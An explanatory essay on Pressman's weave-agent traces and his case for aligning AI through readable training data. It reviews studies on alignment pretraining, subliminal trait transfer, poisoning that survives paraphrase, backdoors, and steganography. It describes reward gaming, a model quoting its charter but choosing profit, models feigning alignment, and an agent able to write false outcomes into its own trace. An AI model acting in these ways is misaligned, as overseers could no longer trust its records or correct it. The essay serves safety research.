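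The specification called for comparing expectation with outcome to make errors easier to notice. The agent noticed on nearly every tick that the player hadn't moved, but failed to find out why. Pressman had wanted RetroInstruct to teach this debugging skill. Neither run is much evidence of how the framework would perform with a 2026 model.

### What a trace contains and how to train on it

The program saves the trace as a JSON file and as the long Python file, which a person can read from top to bottom. The JSON file has a record for each block, including its type, time, text, evaluator question and score. Before the run, the code deletes the user's access token for Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, so that it doesn't leak into the traces. This suggests that Pressman had sharing the traces in mind.

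A trace isn't a completely independent record, because the agent's code can write to it. At block 154 of the Nethack run, the model included a command that added a block to the trace, labelled as its own observation changes. The added text was harmless and only repeated that no changes were necessary. But the same method accepts other block types, so the agent's code could add a false outcome.

In the specification, Pressman proposed that agents could set up training loops for tasks they couldn't yet do and add the collected data to their long-term training corpus. The January code also has a note to add the block descriptions to a tool for tuning. Both are plans, and the published agent code saves traces but doesn't train a model on them.

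Training a model to continue the whole file would be the simplest way to use a trace, but with the Nethack run, this would teach it to press j and wait. It would also teach odd habits that the agent picked up from its own text. For example, one expectation block contained only instructions, in capital letters, to think carefully about the evidence. The evaluator rejected the block, but the agent still copied the instructions into every later expectation up to block 198.

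A developer could instead keep only the ticks whose checks passed, a form of rejection sampling. In the tic-tac-toe run, this would discard the winning move and keep the lucky block from the tick before, because the agent's own test on the winning tick tried to fetch the board after the game had ended, got an error, and returned 0. A filter based on the game's result would keep the winning tick, along with its mistaken account of the board.

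Smaller pieces of the traces look more useful. When the model replaced `subagent` with `self`, the file recorded the broken program, the error message and a version that ran. This is a debugging example with a tested answer, much like the repairs in Easy Prose Repair Diffs, but with a mistake the model actually made. The traces also show which action blocks ran without an error. A developer could use those results as labels to train the evaluator to predict whether a program will run, which it never had to do in either run.

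## Pressman's case for alignment through data

In the RetroInstruct README, JD-P concludes from his replayable MiniHF run that people can store a mind either as text or as weights, the numbers a network learns in training. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Text is a compressed record of thought, so each document preserves part of the thinking that produced it.
2. With enough of these documents, training can pool the recorded thoughts into a model that thinks them.
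3. The model and the part of the corpus it has absorbed therefore contain the same information.
4. Nobody can run the text version, and it is extremely difficult to read a mind's contents from the weights.
5. Developers should therefore alternate between the two. They train thoughts into weights, have the model turn them back into text, and inspect that text as they scale the model up.

Pressman also proposes that AI systems that align or improve themselves should by default output training data, not new weights, unless the job needs online learning. Someone can then read the proposed change before any model learns from it.

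The third step is weaker than it sounds because the replay started from a copy of the same base model, so the saved texts only recorded what tuning had added. The equivalence between text and weights is also close to true by definition, since Pressman compares the model only with the part of the corpus that the model encodes, and nobody can pick out that part by reading. But the practical proposal doesn't depend on the equivalence, because a developer who can throw out bad text before training has a useful check either way.

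### Does text carry what matters?

One objection is that text may not capture what people care about. Pressman calls this an empirical question and offers two pieces of evidence. RLAIF can use concepts that one network has learned to train another to behave in specified ways. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion can draw highly specific pictures from embeddings, the lists of numbers a text model uses to represent a prompt.

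The pictures show that embeddings contain a lot of detail about how things look, but are little evidence that a model will act well after reading about good conduct. RLAIF is more relevant, although Pressman's own runs ended in the "yes" collapse.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested the idea more directly in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They compared four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter language model, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most of the text about AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary web text plus about 1% synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved well in the documents for one version and badly in those for the other.

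The test had 4,174 questions, each with a scenario and two possible actions. The misaligned action was always tempting for an AI with goals of its own, since it might help the AI avoid shutdown or gain resources. The team wrote synthetic documents about scenarios like those in 2,671 of the questions and none for the other 1,503. The base models chose the misaligned action at these rates:

| Training text | Questions with related documents | Questions without |
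|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The drop from 40% to 6% is the most impressive result, because the model had seen no documents written for those questions. The effect persisted after all four versions went through the same instruction tuning and preference training. With a prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the version trained on the good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, against 34% for the ordinary version. Average performance on seven benchmarks fell by two to four percentage points. Adding the documents only in the last 1% of base-model training worked nearly as well after tuning (15.2% misaligned choices, against 13.2% when the documents were present throughout), so developers can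 try this on an existing base model.

These results support Pressman's view that readable text can shape what a model tends to do. However, choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well through a long task, and the team didn't test whether the effect survives reinforcement learning. The data is also hard to audit. The team generated nearly 15 million documents, which would take one person about 85 years to read at one minute each, eight hours a day, so an audit on this scale has to rely on samples or on other models.

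### When the examples disagree with the documents

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect of such documents can be fragile. It used an invented job in which a model assigns ships to trade routes. One group of models trained on documents about dispatchers who follow a seven-clause charter, and another on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. All of them then trained on 8,192 worked examples in which both motives led to the same choice.

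When the team later tested GLM-4.5-Air, the largest model, on cases where the motives conflicted, the charter version followed the charter 90% of the time and the profit version chose profit 92% of the time. The documents had determined what each version learned from ambiguous examples, as Pressman would hope. The team then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. The charter version followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit version chose profit 46% of the time. Those 164 examples were enough to override 190 million tokens of documents.

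The documents also helped less with rules that the examples didn't cover. When the examples demonstrated only five of the seven clauses, GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had never read about the charter. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains shrank further when the documents described those two clauses instead of demonstrating them. This suggests that a corpus of worked examples, like much of RetroInstruct, would teach a value better than a corpus of statements about it.

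This result gives Pressman's case some support. In ordinary conversation, the charter model trained on the 2% of conflicting examples seemed the same as the one trained without them. Both knew the charter and endorsed it at about the same rate. An auditor who only talked to the two models would probably have missed the difference, but one who had the training data could have read the 164 examples. A random sample of 100 rows would include at least one of them about 87% of the time, though the auditor would still have to recognise the conflict.

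This is also a problem for the other half of Pressman's cycle, where a model turns its weights back into text for people to inspect, because what a model writes about its values can be a poor guide to what it will do. In a related experiment with reinforcement learning, a charter-trained model sometimes quoted the charter in its written reasoning and then chose profit anyway.

Another worry is that a capable model might see through documents fabricated to make it good. In the comments on *Alignment Pretraining Shows Promise*, a survey of this research, one reader imagines two kinds of AI that a base model might contain. One is aligned, and the other pretends to be aligned until it has a safe chance to act. If training works like Bayesian updating, then

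odds after training = odds before × P(documents | aligned) / P(documents | pretending)

If both kinds predict the documents equally well, the fraction is 1 and training leaves the odds unchanged.

The survey's author replies that documents can describe AI systems that pass up opportunities to betray anyone for years, which would gradually add evidence that they aren't pretending. He accepts that this evidence is mild, and suspects that simplistic, obviously synthetic stories work better on small models. But in the ship experiments, the smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, was the only one the documents didn't affect at any dose. These experiments don't settle how a very capable model would treat stories about itself, because a model has little reason to distrust stories about shipping.

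### Can hidden messages survive a paraphrase?

Pressman also considers steganography, which means hiding a message inside innocent-looking text. If models could hide thoughts this way, reading their output would be an unreliable way to audit them. He replies that the problem seems formally equivalent to watermarking, in which a program hides a pattern in its choice among words that would all fit. Rewriting the text with a weaker model has so far defeated watermarks because it replaces those words.

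*Subliminal Learning*, a 2025 paper by Cloud and colleagues, describes an effect that makes this reply less convincing. The researchers told one model, the teacher, that it loved owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They then trained a second copy of the same model, the student, on the numbers. The student named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before, although the researchers had filtered out any references to the trait. Teachers with broadly misaligned behaviour also passed it on through numbers. This differs from a secret message because the teacher wasn't asked to hide anything, but it is just as bad for an auditor who can only read the data.

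Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) repeated the experiment with ordinary sentences in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love an animal and then had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences faithfully. A second model scored each paraphrase for fidelity from 0 to 1, and the team kept only those above 0.95. Students trained on 10,000 of these preferred dolphins 19.1 points more often than students of a neutral teacher. For eagles the increase was 11.1 points. The effects were small for elephants and wolves, and there was no significant effect for owls.

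The team also had the dolphin-loving model paraphrase sentences that insulted dolphins. The student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points, though a careful reader of this corpus would expect it to lower that preference, if anything.

In these experiments the biased model did the paraphrasing, so they show that a paraphraser can add a trait of its own but don't quite test Pressman's remedy. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports a data-poisoning attack that survived even when another model paraphrased every sample. Paraphrasing may still remove a simple watermark, but Pressman can't rely on it to make a text safe to train on.

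Researchers disagree about how common the effect is and where it comes from. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reproduces it in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using paraphrased text and a preference for tigers, and finds that a single direction in the model's internal activity carries the preference. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, the tuning method MiniHF uses. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its tuning service works, so that explanation is hard to check on the GPT models where Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect.

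*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) is more encouraging for Pressman. Its method, SALVE, approximately recovers the teacher's hidden prompt from the training data, even when students trained on that data barely change. A program can therefore sometimes find a trait that a person may not see in the text. This has been shown only for traits that came from a prompt, and a trait trained into the teacher may be harder to recover.

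Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking where data came from and testing the model that wrote it. RetroInstruct's licensing rule helps with this, although Pressman adopted it for other reasons. Anyone can download an openly licensed generator and check it for unwanted traits.

### Defences against poisoned data

In the weave-agent specification, JD-P discusses backdoors, which make a model behave normally until it meets some trigger. He cites an Anthropic paper in which backdoors survived safety tuning, and theoretical work on backdoors that nobody could detect by inspecting the weights. He therefore wants the agent to run checks while it works, and proposes several:

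- The agent should use models from different providers, so that a single poisoned model doesn't make every judgment.
- The program should randomly reverse the yes/no questions. A backdoor that always pushes towards "yes" would approve both "Does this plan stay within budget?" and "Does this plan exceed the budget?"
- The program can add noise to a model's internal activity while it classifies something. A backdoor that depends on an exact random string probably relies on fragile features, so noise should disrupt it before it disrupts ordinary understanding.
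- Latent adversarial training assumes that something has sabotaged part of the network and trains later layers to compensate.

Pressman admits that deeper backdoors could probably defeat the last of these. He worries mainly about malicious text from the open web, not a provider that poisons its own model. The specification reports no tests of any of the four.

Subliminal traits would be difficult for the middle two. A general preference doesn't depend on a trigger string that noise could destroy, and a model that favours a certain outcome could answer both versions of a question consistently. Using unrelated models looks more promising, because most of the evidence for subliminal learning comes from pairs of the same model. Draganov and colleagues' results make this less reassuring, though.

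For attacks from outside, such as a web page designed to hijack the agent, Pressman suggests pairing a classifier with a model that predicts what will happen next. If an attacker gets the classifier to label a dangerous page harmless, the predictor will predict harmless events, and the real ones will soon contradict it. If the predictor instead predicts the real events, the agent can classify those predictions and stop in time. In the first case, the agent detects the problem only after something has happened, and it also has to understand the mismatch, which it failed to do in the Nethack run.

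### Values as a way of planning

The specification also has an account of what values are. People want some things for their own sake and others, such as money, because they help to get something else. JD-P argues that this second kind, called instrumental values, are "priors over plans". People lean towards plans that involve having money before they work out the details, because such plans have tended to work.

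He took this partly from the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in both memory and planning. His hypothesis is that people plan by retrieving sequences of actions that worked before and adapting them to new situations. Aligning an agent's values therefore mostly means aligning the way it plans. Weave-agent plans by searching through candidate texts and asking yes/no questions about them, so Pressman lists three requirements:

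1. The model that answers the questions needs good representations of human values.
2. The model that writes the evaluations has to resist Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its purpose once someone optimises for it. It has to do this even during reinforcement learning.
3. The agent needs an ethical prior over actions, so that it rarely proposes unethical ones in the first place.

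The third requirement gives less protection as the agent searches more. Suppose the model proposes a certain unethical plan once in a thousand samples. The plan has about a 3% chance of appearing in a search of 32 samples, and over a 99% chance in a search of 5,000. If the evaluator overrates the plan, the larger search will probably choose it. Safety then depends mostly on the second requirement, and in the published runs the agent's evaluations were poor even when nothing was optimizing against them.

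Pressman also says little about what the agent should want for its own sake. In weave-agent, the agent's goals come from the user's task and its tests, so a well-aligned planner could still pursue a bad task.

Pressman worries that the model's idea of human values could break down under a strong search, much as small changes to an image can fool a classifier. He proposes many rounds of tuning that each keep the model close to what it has already learned. He compares this to sleep, when the brain consolidates the day's memories. In a similar process, which he calls "dreaming, prayer, or value affirmation", the agent would generate synthetic text that connects new experiences with its established values and past commitments, then train on that text.

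Dreaming fits the README's rule because people could read the dreams before the agent learned from them. It is still a plan, and the ship experiments suggest a difficulty. If 2% of conflicting examples can outweigh 190 million tokens about a charter, a few episodes in which the agent benefited from cheating might outweigh many affirmations. The developer would have to find those episodes in the traces and remove or correct them.

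### Gaming rewards and the trouble with p(doom)

By late 2025 Pressman had worked on reinforcement learning for weave-agent, and he said he spent most of that project trying to stop the model from gaming its rewards. In his experience, gaming often begins as a tic. The "yes" collapse, for example, starts with a model that repeats the word slightly too often. Stopping the tic early can prevent a cleverer form of gaming from developing, but he considers this only "a baby gate", because a good enough planner will eventually find that tampering with the reward is easier than doing the work.

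He therefore wants an agent that writes honest tests for itself at several timescales. Training would start with tasks whose results a program can verify, to teach the agent that cheating on a small step ruins the larger plan. He compares this to how most people avoid heroin even though they know it would feel good, because they have learned to fear that kind of reward.

One reader asked why developers couldn't keep adding narrow patches until the model was clever enough to hide its cheating. Pressman answered that such an agent wouldn't be worth using, because a person would have to check all of its tests in case it had subtly misspecified them, which defeats the purpose of automating the work. Another reader thought ordinary engineering could do more than Pressman acknowledged. This reader suggested that one instance of a model could write the tests and another the code, and that a program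 could insert bugs to see whether the tests catch them. Weave-agent would have benefited from separating the writing of tests and code, because the same model wrote its actions and its checks.

Pressman is fairly optimistic about how models learn values. Older arguments about AI risk assumed that programmers would have to write a concept like happiness in code, and that an AI would understand what they meant only once it was too powerful to correct. Networks trained on human text learn usable versions of such concepts much earlier. He also cites evidence that different large models learn similar representations of the world. He thinks this has turned a problem nobody knew how to approach into one that is "merely tricky". But he rejects the idea that alignment will happen by default, and expects bad results from naive reinforcement learning against a model's judgments.

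Readers objected that even if a model contains a concept of human values, people may not be able to extract it and make it another model's goal. Another objection was that attacks on image classifiers suggest that learned concepts only partly overlap with human ones, and that a little optimisation is enough to reveal the difference. Others pointed out that labs use a growing share of their computing power for reinforcement learning. Pressman agreed that this should make people less confident that the similarity between models will extend to human-level AI.

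Similar distinctions make him distrust a single "p(doom)", the probability that AI leads to catastrophe. He had sometimes given 12% in private, but he thinks the number combines outcomes with different causes and very different moral weight. He considers an AI that kills everyone and fills the universe with paperclips much worse than one that also kills everyone but leaves behind conscious beings who care about each other. He also objects to people treating any figure above 10% as settling what to do about AI.

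He then gave his own probabilities that future AIs would be conscious, exist as separate minds, care about each other, get bored, avoid gaming their own rewards and keep learning. Multiplying them gave about 46% for all six, which he lowered to a third because the list was incomplete. Multiplying the chances of each one failing gave about 0.00004% for a paperclip-style outcome with nothing of value.

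Readers noted that these calculations treat the six properties as independent, which they probably aren't. An AI could also have all six and still want to make paperclips, so the tiny second figure doesn't measure that risk. If a good future needs every property on the list, Pressman's numbers imply about a 54% chance that the future loses most of its value.
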